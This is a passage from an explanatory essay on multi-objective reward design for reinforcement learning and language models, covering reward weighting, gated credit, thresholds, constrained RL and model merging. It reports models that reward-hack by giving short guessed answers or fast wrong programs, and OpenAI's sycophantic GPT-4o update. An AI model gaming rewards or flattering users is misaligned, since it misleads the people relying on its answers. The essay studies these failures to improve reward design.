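Li and colleagues then trained real models, mainly Qwen3 with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on hard maths problems. The brevity reward went to answers under 200 tokens. In a second set of runs, the auxiliary reward went to any answer whose final number was negative. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer, so this reward imitates a faulty grader. These runs therefore provide no evidence about sound objectives, and only the brevity runs bear on the critics' objection.

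They also tried other ways of combining the rewards. One, from *MO-GRPO* (2025), standardised each reward separately before adding them. Another used the lower of the two rewards, so an answer had to earn both. A *Lagrangian* rule added the auxiliary reward with a weight that rose while fewer than half the answers earned it and fell once more than half did. Their own proposal, gated credit, counted the auxiliary reward only if the answer was correct. The table gives each model's pass@4, the share of new problems it solved in at least one of four attempts.

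| Training reward | Brevity, 1.7B | Brevity, 4B | Negative answer, 1.7B | Negative answer, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal sum | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Equal sum, no division by standard deviation | 0.174 | 0.212 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | 0.616 |
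| Each reward standardised separately | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Lower of the two | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
| Gated credit | 0.453 | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.632 |

With the brevity reward, every method except gating left the 4B model solving about a third as many problems as it did when trained on correctness alone. Its average answer shrank from 310 tokens to nine, enough only for a formatted guess. The 0.9/0.1 weights did no better than equal ones. With the negative-answer reward, the 0.9/0.1 weights worked at 4B but failed at 1.7B, so a developer who tested them on one model would have learned little about the other. Li and colleagues also tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but nearly all answers ended up negative in every run.

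Programming tasks gave a similar result. The auxiliary reward went to programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, and fast, correct programs existed. The 4B model trained on the equal sum learned to write fast programs that were wrong. Its pass@4 was 0.350, compared with 0.593 when trained on correctness alone and 0.595 with gating.

The brevity reward did less damage on some other models. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with the limit for a short answer set at 512 tokens, was correct on 57.9% of single attempts after training on the sum, compared with 70.8% after training on correctness alone. Its behaviour swung back and forth during training. Two Llama models stayed above 60% with the Lagrangian rule, close to what gating achieved. Li and colleagues designed all the auxiliary rewards to be much easier to earn than correctness, so we can't infer from these results how often ordinary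 reward mixtures collapse.

### How much of the collapse comes from training

If a model ends up guessing, either guessing earns the highest combined reward, in which case the reward is misspecified, or another policy would score higher and training failed to find it. Li and colleagues report enough data to check which is true for the 4B model with the brevity reward. The first two columns of numbers are their measurements for single attempts, and the last two are calculated from them.

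| Trained with | Correct | Short | Score on equal weights | Score on 0.9/0.1 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 0.207 | 1.000 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 0.9/0.1 sum | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Correctness only | 0.503 | 0.199 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Gated credit | 0.438 | 0.705 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

The guessing model scores highest of the four when the objectives are weighted equally. Training optimized the reward as specified, but that reward was wrong for anyone who cares mainly about correct answers. This is a simple example of the critics' point, since both objectives were reasonable and the error was in the tradeoff between them.

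With 0.9/0.1 weights, the result is different. The model trained on this combined reward scored 0.28 on it, while the model trained without the brevity reward scored 0.47. The better model therefore scored higher on the combined reward, but training on that reward still produced the worse one. Li and colleagues define multi-reward hacking as a conflict between the true reward and the *best* policy under the combined reward. This run doesn't meet that definition, because guessing was not the best policy under the combined reward.

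Two other runs also point to training. The rule that takes the lower of the two rewards only rewards answers that are both correct and short. The 4B model trained on this rule produced such answers 20.5% of the time, while the gated model produced them 33.2% of the time, so the gated model scored higher on the rule than the model trained on it. The model trained on the rule probably drifted towards guessing because long correct answers get no reward and a lucky guess gets the full reward.

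In the Lagrangian run, the weight on brevity fell to zero within about twenty steps once more than half the answers were short, and training continued on correctness alone. The 4B model still finished with a pass@4 of 0.222, compared with 0.634 for the same model trained on correctness from the start. By the time the brevity weight reached zero, the model was presumably producing so few worked solutions that the algorithm had little to reinforce.

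Part of the trouble with small weights comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model gives eight answers to a hard problem. None is correct, and two are short. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the two short answers earn 0.1 each and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.0433, so each short answer has an advantage of

(0.1 − 0.025) / 0.0433 = 1.73.

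If the weight on brevity were 0.001, the mean and standard deviation would shrink by the same factor, and the advantage would still be 1.73. In groups without a correct answer, any positive weight on brevity has the same effect as a weight of 1.

But if just one of the other six answers is correct and earns 0.9, its advantage is 2.62, and the short wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.13. So the small weight has its intended effect on problems the model can sometimes solve, and no effect on those it can't. Before training, the 4B model was correct on only 4.8% of its attempts at new problems. If the training problems were about as hard, at least two thirds of the groups of eight would have contained no correct answer.

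Li and colleagues calculated how much this shifts the safe range of weights in their three-strategy model, assuming that no answer can be both short and correct. Without the division, training settles on working whenever the ratio of brevity's weight to correctness's weight is below ρ. With the division and ρ = 0.5, the highest safe ratio was 0.52 if the model began by mostly working and 0.29 if it began by mostly guessing. With ρ = 0.2, they found no safe ratio from either start, even down to 0.001. A real training set mixes easy and hard problems, so one weight would have to suit them all.

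This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't isolate it. The obvious test would be to train with 0.9/0.1 weights without dividing by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues left out the division only for the equal sum, which their theory already predicts will fail. They also tested a penalty for moving away from the original model. A weak penalty didn't prevent the collapse, and a strong one kept the model from learning much.

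This result supports the critics' objection in one way and weakens it in another. Designers can choose weights that match their preferences and still get the wrong behaviour, so specifying a tradeoff is even harder than the critics suppose. But a better algorithm might fix that kind of failure without changing the weights, whereas no algorithm will correct an equal sum if the designers don't value the two rewards equally.

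### Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct

Gated credit replaces the sum with the formula

R = R_P(1 + λR_A) / (1 + λ),

where R_P is the correctness reward, R_A the auxiliary one and λ a positive number. With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whether it is short or not, a correct long answer earns ½, and a correct short answer earns 1. Guessing for the sake of brevity no longer pays. In the three-strategy model, Li and colleagues prove that training then settles on working from any starting point, for any positive λ, as long as ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

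The 4B model trained this way wrote answers 44% shorter than the correctness-only model's and lost about five points of pass@4. The method was also much less sensitive to λ than the weighted sums were to their weights. When Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.25 to 4 on the 1.7B model, single-attempt accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, compared with 31.0% for correctness alone and 11.9% for the equal sum. The difficulty of choosing a tradeoff therefore depends partly on the form of the rule, since a bad choice of λ lowers accuracy by a few points, while a bad choice of weight may leave the model failing at the task.

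Rewarding brevity still lowered accuracy on the two Llama models. With gating, they scored 65.7% and 62.7%, against 76.6% for both when only correctness was rewarded. The designers have to decide whether shorter answers are worth the lost accuracy.

Someone also has to decide which objective is primary. Li and colleagues automate this choice with a trial. They train a copy of the model on each reward separately for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved from the original, and make the reward with the least movement the primary one. They reason that a reward open to shortcuts pulls the model towards strange behaviour it would almost never have shown before. The trial picked correctness in every setting they tried. But the objective people care about most may require a big change to the model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that little movement doesn't guarantee agreement with the true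 reward, and that their method doesn't cover cases with several primary objectives or none.

The care robot may be one of those cases. An engineer could make compliance primary and give credit for autonomy only when the patient has taken the medicine. That would settle a dispute between doctors and patients in the doctors' favour, and measuring the robot's learning could not show whether this was right. It is easy to make correctness primary over brevity, because hardly anyone wants a short answer that is wrong.

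### Units and automatic weights

A weight only has meaning relative to the units of the reward it multiplies. If an engineer records the robot's compliance as a percentage and leaves autonomy on a scale from 0 to 1, equal weights of 0.5 give a1 a score of 100 × 0.5 = 50 and a2 a score of 50 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 25.5. The robot picks a1, although equal weights favour a2 when both objectives are on the same scale. The change of units makes compliance count 100 times as much, even though nobody chose that. The spread of a reward also matters, because an objective that barely varies between the available policies has little influence on which one scores highest.

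*MO-GRPO* addresses this by standardising each reward before adding them up. For each answer, the algorithm calculates

(r₁ − mean₁)/s₁ + (r₂ − mean₂)/s₂ + …,

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two rewards within the group. Changing the units no longer has any effect, so developers don't need to tune the scales by hand. The paper shows that all the rewards then contribute evenly to the quantity that training optimises. It also reports better results than ordinary GRPO on simple choice problems, on translation from English into Japanese and Chinese, and on following instructions.

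Dividing by s₁ and s₂ still weights the rewards, by 1/s₁ and 1/s₂, and these weights depend on which answers are in the group. When the group contains all five of the robot's actions, the formula gives compliance 1.99 times the weight of autonomy, and a2 has the highest total. Removing a5, which did not have the highest total, raises the ratio to 2.07 and gives a1 the highest total instead. Neither ratio depends on what the patient or the owner wants.

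The method can also boost a shortcut because it is rare. In a group with six correct long answers, one wrong long answer and one wrong short answer, only one answer in eight earns the brevity reward, so that reward has a smaller standard deviation and a larger weight. The wrong short answer gets −1.73 for correctness and +2.65 for brevity, a total of +0.91, while each correct answer gets only +0.20. Training will therefore push the model towards the wrong short answer more strongly than towards any single correct answer.

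Li and colleagues found this effect in their three-strategy model, where separate standardisation sometimes amplified rare guesses until guessing took over. With ρ = 0.9, η = 0.2 and a start that favoured working, separate standardisation stayed with working, while the ordinary sum switched to guessing. But in their experiments with real language models, separate standardisation collapsed in every maths setting, as the table above shows. The two papers don't contradict each other, because separate standardisation may help when several rewards are about equally hard to earn and matter about equally, and Li and colleagues studied rewards that differ in both difficulty and importance.

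Li and colleagues also mention two related methods that they didn't test. GDPO (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward before adding them, as *MO-GRPO* does. Dynamic reward weighting (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces fixed weights with learned ones. However well such methods work, somebody still has to decide what the automatic weights should achieve. One possible aim is for each reward to contribute equally, but that is probably the wrong aim when the rewards are for correctness and brevity. Developers also decide which rewards to include. If they measure style in three ways and correctness in one, equal contributions give style three quarters of the influence.

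Adding a reward can have a similar effect in a commercial product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of its release because it had become too flattering and agreeable. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

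This resembles what Li and colleagues produced in their experiments, but OpenAI offered its account as an early assessment and didn't publish the weights or a comparison run without the new signal. The update also contained other changes. OpenAI acknowledged that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal may have been a flawed objective as well as having too much influence. The published account doesn't distinguish between these problems.

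## Thresholds and priority orders as substitutes for weights

A designer who sets a weight has to guess what behaviour it will produce, whereas a threshold lets her specify part of the behaviour directly. For example, she can require that the patient keep a certain amount of autonomy and have the robot maximise compliance within that limit. This is easier if she knows what level she needs but not how much of one objective she would give up for another.

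### A minimum level of autonomy for the care robot

The *thresholded priority rule* first compares actions by min(autonomy, T), which counts autonomy only up to a threshold T, and then breaks ties by compliance. All actions that reach T tie in the first step, so the rule picks the one with the highest compliance. If no action reaches T, it picks the one with the most autonomy.

| Threshold T on autonomy | Action selected | Compliance | Autonomy |
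|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a1 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| above 0, up to 0.10 | a3 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| above 0.10, up to 0.35 | a4 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| above 0.35, up to 0.65 | a5 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| above 0.65, up to 1 | a2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The rule can select a3, a4 and a5, which no weighted sum selects. But which of the five actions it selects depends only on T, so an owner who doesn't know what to set T to is no better off than one who doesn't know what weights to use.

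Errors in T often do no harm, since every value from 0.36 to 0.65 selects a5. But at the edge of a range, even a tiny error matters. Raising T from 0.65 to 0.66 switches the robot to a2, which lowers compliance by 0.10. A small forecast error can have the same effect even when T is right. With T = 0.65, a robot that estimates the autonomy of a5 at 0.64 will pick a2. Under a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1, an error of 0.01 in one forecast can lower the weighted score of the chosen action by at most 0.01.

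Under a threshold, autonomy also has absolute priority until it reaches T, and any autonomy beyond T has no value. Suppose T = 0.35, so the robot picks a4, worth (0.75, 0.35). If engineers add an action worth (0.74, 0.95), the robot still picks a4 and gives up 0.60 of autonomy for 0.01 of compliance. If they instead add one worth (0.99, 0.34), the robot rejects it and gives up 0.24 of compliance for 0.01 of autonomy. Few owners would agree with either decision.

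Somebody must also decide which objective gets the threshold. A doctor might demand compliance of at least 0.70 and let the robot maximise autonomy. This rule also selects a4, but once the action scoring (0.74, 0.95) is available, the robot switches to it under the doctor's rule and not under the owner's.

Without a threshold, the lower objective in a priority order matters only when options tie exactly on the higher one. Such ties are rare between measured values, so the lower objective hardly ever affects the choice. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) accepts that priority orders suit only objectives that people would never trade off, which may be uncommon in practice. For AI safety, it suggests giving a system the first objective of staying inside a sandbox and the second of doing its task.

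Agents can learn to follow priority orders. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) proves that its algorithms converge to policies that are optimal under such an order, and also uses them to impose safety constraints. Thresholds are harder because, as with other non-linear rules, the best next action can depend on rewards already received. Many standard methods calculate the value of a situation with the Bellman equation, which leaves those rewards out. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) reports that the few earlier methods for such tasks were heuristics without guarantees, and that some could fail to reach the goal. A designer can therefore write down the right T and still not get the policy it selects.

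### Choosing an outcome instead of a price

OpenAI's announcement of *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments for training robots safely, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine before training and may set it too low, as in the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues audited. In *constrained* reinforcement learning, the designer fixes an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

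Ray, Achiam and Amodei give a more exact reason in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that accompanied the release. A designer cannot convert a safety requirement into the right penalty, or check a penalty against the requirement, before running the algorithm. They also argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which lowering the measured risk no longer makes the system usefully safer. For such a requirement, it is correct to ignore further reductions in risk beyond the threshold.

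They also discuss the objection that constrained reinforcement learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it", because someone still has to write the cost functions. They reply that developers can learn costs from human data, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that prohibitions will be easier to learn and to transfer between tasks than a single reward would be. A rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is assembling, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next. If they are right, constraints still move the problem, but into a form that is easier to solve. The paper's experiments don't test this, because the environments come with the cost functions already written.

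The experiments do test whether agents can keep to a limit. Ray and colleagues trained robots in 18 environments and allowed an average of 25 steps with an unsafe interaction per run of 1,000 steps. Two standard algorithms with automatically adjusted penalties came close to meeting this limit. Their excess over it was only 2% to 3% of an unconstrained algorithm's, but their task scores fell to between 24% and 33% of the unconstrained score, and to almost nothing with a four-legged robot.

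So fixing the outcome gave the designers roughly the safety they asked for, but they learned only afterwards how much task performance they had given up. Some of that loss may be avoidable, since Ray and colleagues report that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe walking at all. A designer who saw such a loss might still want to reconsider the limit.

The limit itself also contains tradeoffs. Ray and colleagues merged all the hazards into one cost, so bumping a fragile vase counted as much as touching a moving object. The limit applied to the average across runs, so a robot with no unsafe steps in half its runs and 50 in the other half would meet it. They mention alternatives that cap the probability of a bad run or the average cost of the worst runs, but a designer still has to choose among these.

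### The exchange rate implied by a threshold

The algorithms that adjust the fine use a *Lagrange multiplier*, which is a weight that changes during training. Suppose an agent should maximise V₁ while keeping V₂ at T or above. The algorithm works with the quantity

L = V₁ + μ(V₂ − T),

where μ is the multiplier and can't be negative. The algorithm changes the policy to raise L, increases μ while V₂ is below T and decreases it while V₂ is above T. At any given moment μT is a constant, so the agent is maximising a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on V₁ and μ on V₂.

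When training settles, μ is the exchange rate that the threshold implies. Consider a small change of policy that alters the two values by ΔV₁ and ΔV₂. If the opposite change is also possible and neither raises L, then

ΔV₁ + μΔV₂ = 0, so μ = −ΔV₁/ΔV₂.

Raising the threshold slightly therefore reduces V₁ by μ units for each extra unit of V₂ required. If the agent would exceed the threshold anyway, μ is zero and the threshold does not reduce V₁.

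If the care robot could randomise, its best policy with autonomy T would mix a1 and a2 and have compliance 1 − 0.5T. The multiplier would be 0.5 for any threshold between 0 and 1, the same exchange rate as weights of 2/3 and 1/3. A better robot could also take an action worth (0.90, 0.40).

| Threshold on autonomy | Compliance before | μ before | Compliance after | μ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
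| 0.35 | 0.825 | 0.50 | 0.913 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.750 | 0.50 | 0.833 | 0.67 |

Adding the new action changes how much the robot must give up for each extra unit of autonomy, even though the threshold stays fixed. At a threshold of 0.35, the robot gives up less per unit than before because it can mix a1 with the new action. At 0.50, it gives up more per unit because it has to mix the new action with a2.

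Fixed weights, by contrast, can let autonomy fall when a new action becomes available. An owner with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 might have settled on the even mixture of a1 and a2, which gives autonomy 0.50. With the new action available, the same weights select (0.90, 0.40), so autonomy falls to 0.40. A threshold of 0.50 would prevent this, which is right if the patient is entitled to that much. But if the owner chose 0.50 only because it was a good trade-off among the actions then available, the threshold keeps a choice she would no longer make.

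The multiplier method fails for the care robot in the running example because the robot can't randomise. The weighted sum selects a1 when μ is below 0.5 and a2 when μ is above 0.5. If T = 0.35, autonomy is too low while the robot follows a1, so μ rises until the robot switches to a2. Autonomy is then higher than necessary, so μ falls until the robot switches back. Over a long training run, the robot spends 35% of its time on a2, which makes its average autonomy exactly 0.35. But when training stops, it will be following either a1 or a2, never a4, which is the action the threshold selects.

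*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises multiplier methods for language models on similar grounds. Their guarantees hold only for an average over training, and developers can't average the parameters of a large model to obtain one that meets the limit. The paper proposes a fixed penalty that applies only to the amount by which a policy exceeds its limit on harm. For the care robot, the equivalent is

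score = compliance − λ × max(0, T − autonomy).

With T = 0.50, any λ above 1 selects a5, which meets the threshold. The designer therefore needs only a large enough penalty, rather than an exact one, but how large depends on the available actions. At T = 0.66, a5 misses the threshold by 0.01, and the robot meets the threshold only if λ is above 10.

### Limits with and without meaningful units

Thresholds work best when people outside the engineering team can state and check them. For example, a regulator might allow one crash per million kilometres. By the calculation in the previous section, a car making 10 km trips then needs a crash penalty about 100,000 times its reward for arriving. If its trips shorten to 5 km, the penalty must double, but the legal limit stays the same. The regulator can check crash records against the limit without knowing the reward function.

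For the care robot, compliance could be measured as the share of prescribed doses taken, so a doctor can say what 0.75 means, but an autonomy score of 0.35 has no meaning until somebody explains how to measure autonomy.

The scores that developers use to train language models can be even harder to interpret. Developers often fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

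probability that A is preferred to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B))),

where R is the score. Only the difference between two scores affects the prediction. Adding 5 to every score would leave the reward model just as accurate, but a language model that failed a given threshold might now pass it. A weighted sum would still rank all policies the same way, because every total would rise by the same amount. For scores like these, a threshold is therefore less well defined than a weight.

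Developers can fix this by measuring from a reference point, such as the score of the original model's answer. Under the formula, an answer one point above the reference is preferred to it 73% of the time, but developers still have to decide whether 73% is enough.

Technical papers often take this decision as given. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) assumes Bradley–Terry scores and then specifies minimum levels for the constrained objectives. Safe RLHF, a method for training language models on human preferences, maximises a learned helpfulness score while keeping the average of a learned harm score at or below a limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several successors, including one that requires high confidence that the model meets the limit and another that constrains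 the whole distribution of harm instead of its average. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and balances helpfulness against harm while the model is generating text. With all of these methods, somebody still has to set a standard for acceptable harm.

### Finding thresholds by experiment

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, looked for thresholds by experiment. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One, METEOR, measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a reference reply. The other checked whether the two replies had the same intent, such as informing or asking a question. Each reward was a useful guide up to a certain level, which they call a *proxy point*, but higher rewards beyond it went with worse text.

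To find the proxy points, they trained agents on each reward separately and recorded both rewards along with a separate evaluation score. They then fitted a surface to the data and took its peak. In the main runs, the proxy points were 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent. The final agents had to hit both while staying as close as possible to the original model, and the algorithm learned the multipliers.

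This method scored higher on the evaluation than training on a weighted sum. Tuning the weights and finding the proxy points each took ten runs, so the comparison was fair in that respect. The constrained agents also remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. These results are direct evidence that searching for thresholds can work better than searching for weights, though only for two rewards, one task and a small model.

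The thresholds still had to be fairly accurate. With targets 10% too low, the agents improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score. With targets 10% too high, the agents pushed both rewards past the point where those rewards were useful. Estimating the proxy points separately also gave worse results than estimating them jointly, because the two rewards were correlated.

The evaluation score that served as the ground truth was itself a weighted sum of six other automatic measures, with half the weight on wording and half on diversity. A different split might have produced different thresholds, so the tradeoff had moved from the rewards into the evaluation. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that they wanted an evaluation on which too much optimisation would do visible harm, and did not try to model human preferences. Their results test the method but can't show whether people would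 have preferred the text.

Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every method they considered needs at least some access to the true objective. This weakens the case for thresholds as a solution to reward specification, since designers who can measure what they want have already solved much of the problem. But it may be practical to measure the true objective occasionally even when it isn't practical to measure it for every answer. They also tried a search that adjusts the thresholds during a single run, with a limited number of evaluations. It saved a lot of computing, but they had to start it near the original model's scores to keep it from proposing targets that no agent could reach. They caution that the range of reachable targets was small, so the search had a moderate chance of starting near a good one.

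*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the same approach to a learned reward model, but still located the proxy point by checking against a "gold" model that stood in for the truth. Even a well-chosen target doesn't prevent an agent from learning unwanted behavior while reaching it. In Li and colleagues' Lagrangian run, the agent met its brevity target but kept guessing.

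### A priority order that penalises improvement

Designers can also make mistakes when they turn a priority order into a reward. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter language model to write research proposals. A second model judges each proposal on nine yes-or-no criteria, of which five are primary (grounding, feasibility, problem, risk and method) and four are secondary (layout, writing, innovation and length). The paper describes the reward as lexicographic, meaning a proposal must satisfy the primary criteria before the secondary ones count.

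Under the printed formula, however, if a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is how many of all nine criteria it meets.

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |

A perfect proposal earns 5, while one that fails two primary criteria can earn 7. Fixing one of those two failures lowers the reward from 7 to 4. The paper's explanation of the formula describes the same rule, so the formula is probably not a misprint, although the training code may differ.

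Many of the trained model's proposals were probably close to the point where further improvement would lower the reward. After one round of revision, they met 3.2 of the five primary criteria on average, according to a different judge from the one used in training. *EvoIdeator* interprets the model's weak results on innovation and length as a sign that the priorities worked as intended. But the trained model's innovation score after revision was 0.47, slightly above the untrained model's 0.41. The main experiments also don't compare the priority rule with a plain count of all nine criteria, so they don't show whether the rule helped or did harm.

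A correct version is easy to write:

reward = 5 × (primary criteria met) + (secondary criteria met).

The secondary criteria can add at most 4 points, so one more primary criterion always outweighs them. A perfect proposal earns 29 points, and one that meets three primary and four secondary criteria earns 19. This formula is a weighted sum with weights of 5 and 1, so for a short checklist the designers could have expressed their priority order in weights.

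## Letting people choose among policies after learning

Designers who can't predict what behaviour a weight or threshold will produce can put off the choice until they can see the behaviour. The agent first learns a set of policies that make different tradeoffs. The designers then show people how each policy performs on each objective, and those people pick one for the agent to follow. Hayes and colleagues call this the *decision-support scenario*, a term they take from a 2013 survey by Roijers, Vamplew, Whiteson and Dazeley. For the dam, a local council could compare each policy's power, irrigation and flood risk and choose one without stating how many megawatts would make up for a flood.

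The council's choice still implies a tradeoff, but it is easier to make than a choice of weights. The care robot's owner doesn't have to guess what a weight of 0.6 would do. She can see that a4 gives 0.75 compliance and 0.35 autonomy, compare it with the other four actions and pick it, although no weighted sum would have selected it.

Looking at many policies can also turn up better ones than the first acceptable policy. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly while losing little torque. In the first study, researchers trained a controller on a single reward that covered both aims, and it performed acceptably. Researchers in the second study tried several rules for combining the two aims, with different settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than those in the first.

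### Which policies the set must contain

A *coverage set* contains a best policy for every combination rule that people might turn out to have. Let U be the class of possible rules. A set S is a coverage set if, for every rule u in U, it contains a policy π such that

u(V(π)) ≥ u(V(π′)) for every available policy π′.

Hayes and colleagues also require each policy in S to be best under at least one rule, so the set has no useless members.

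The size of the set depends on U. If the owner's preferences must take the form of a weighted sum, a1 and a2 are enough for the care robot, because one of them scores highest under any weight. If U contains every rule that never penalises an improvement, the set needs all five actions, since each is best under some Chebyshev weights. Hayes and colleagues note that the smaller set is also enough for non-linear rules if designers may mix its policies at random. But if a patient refuses random treatment, an engineer who relied on this would leave a4 out of the owner's options.

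An algorithm called *optimistic linear support* builds the smaller set. Hayes and colleagues trace it to a method for planning with incomplete information. With two objectives, it works as follows:

1. Train once on each objective alone. The care robot learns a1 and a2.
2. Find the weight at which the two policies tie. For a1 and a2, this is a weight w of 2/3 on compliance, where both score 0.667.
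3. Train at that weight. If a policy scores higher than the tie, add it to the set, find the new ties and repeat. If none does, stop.

The other three actions score at most 0.633 at w = 2/3, so the algorithm stops after three training runs. It doesn't have to try the weights in between because each policy's score is a straight line in w. The best available score is therefore a convex curve, which never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Between w = 0 and w = 2/3, that straight line is the score of a2, so no policy can beat a2 there. By the same argument, no policy can beat a1 between w = 2/3 and w = 1.

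Suppose the robot could also take the action worth (0.90, 0.40). The third run would find it, with a score of 0.733. This action ties with a2 at w = 0.6 and with a1 at w = 0.8. Two more runs at those weights find nothing better, so the algorithm stops after five runs. When several such weights are left to test, it starts with the one where the score could rise most, which is why it is called optimistic.

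The argument assumes that each run finds the best policy for its weight, which neural networks don't guarantee. The algorithm also can't find a4, however long it runs. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) therefore aims for the whole Pareto front, assuming that the owner's rule is unknown but always rewards improvement. Another way to save on training is to learn all the policies together. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains one network that takes any weights and outputs the parameters of a policy for them, so it needs no further training for a new preference.

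### Merging language models

With language models, a separate training run for every weighting quickly becomes too expensive. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, point out that a small change in preference can require a very different model, so developers would have to store practically one network per preference. They propose training one model per reward and averaging the models' parameters:

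1. Copy one pre-trained model and fine-tune each copy on a single reward, giving parameters θ₁ and θ₂.
2. Merge the copies into a new model with parameters λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂, for several values of λ between 0 and 1.
3. Keep the merged model that suits the user best.

Two rewards need only two training runs, and each merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals. Averaging parameters might not produce a working model, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on the copies staying close to their common starting point. They assume that a merged model scores at least as high on every reward as the weighted average of the separate models' scores, and they test this in experiments. They add that the property does not hold for networks trained from scratch.

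The care robot's options could not satisfy this assumption, because an even merge of a1 and a2 would have to reach at least (0.75, 0.50), and none of the robot's actions does. The method therefore suits problems where the front bulges outwards, which are also the problems where weighted sums can reach every tradeoff.

The merged models' results were close to those of models trained separately on many weightings, which takes more compute. Rame and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7b, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to summarise text, using one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They measured the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for separate training. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for merging and 1.186 for separate training.

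They also applied the method to a simulated humanoid, whose usual reward is its speed minus α times its effort. Finding a good α is difficult, so they trained one walker with α = 0 and another with α = 1, then merged the two in different proportions. A walker trained directly with α = 0.5 did slightly better than the merged ones, but merging let them wait until after training, when they could watch the walker move, to decide how cautious it should be.

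All these experiments used reward scores in place of a person's choice. The results show that merging can produce a good range of options with little compute, but they don't show whether people choose well among them.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, show where merging can go wrong. They use a model with just two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

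r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

Training on r₁ alone gives (1, 1), and training on r₂ alone gives (3, −1). A user who values the rewards equally would get the even merge, (2, 0), but the best model for this user is (2, −0.6). Xie and colleagues instead train the two starting models on 60–40 and 40–60 mixtures of the rewards, then merge those models. The table also lists the scores and the best model that any merge of the original two could give.

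| Model for a user with equal weights | x, y | r₁ | r₂ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even merge of the two original models | 2, 0 | −2.00 | −5.00 | −3.50 |
| Best merge of the two original models | 2.43, −0.43 | −4.08 | −1.63 | −2.86 |
| Even merge after training on mixed rewards | 2, −0.58 | −3.51 | −1.69 | −2.60 |
| Trained directly on the average | 2, −0.6 | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.60 |

The even merge falls 0.90 short of the best score, and 0.64 of that comes from using the user's weights as the merging proportions. A user who tried several merges and compared the results would avoid most of the loss, even with the original models. This is a small argument for choosing by outcome, because a user who stated her weights perfectly could still receive the wrong model.

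Xie and colleagues report that their method also beats existing merging methods on real language models, reaching better tradeoffs and following the user's weights more closely. In newer work, *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) aims to widen the choice by reaching the parts of the front that curve inwards, where options like a4 lie. *One Model for All* (2026) replaces the separate models with a single model trained to follow any weights, and reports better control than Rewarded Soups.

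Most such papers judge a method by the area or volume its front covers, or by its average score over many preferences. A model can score well on average and still serve some users badly. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) therefore also measures the *preference gap*, the spread between the preferences a model serves best and worst.

### Learning a preference from comparisons

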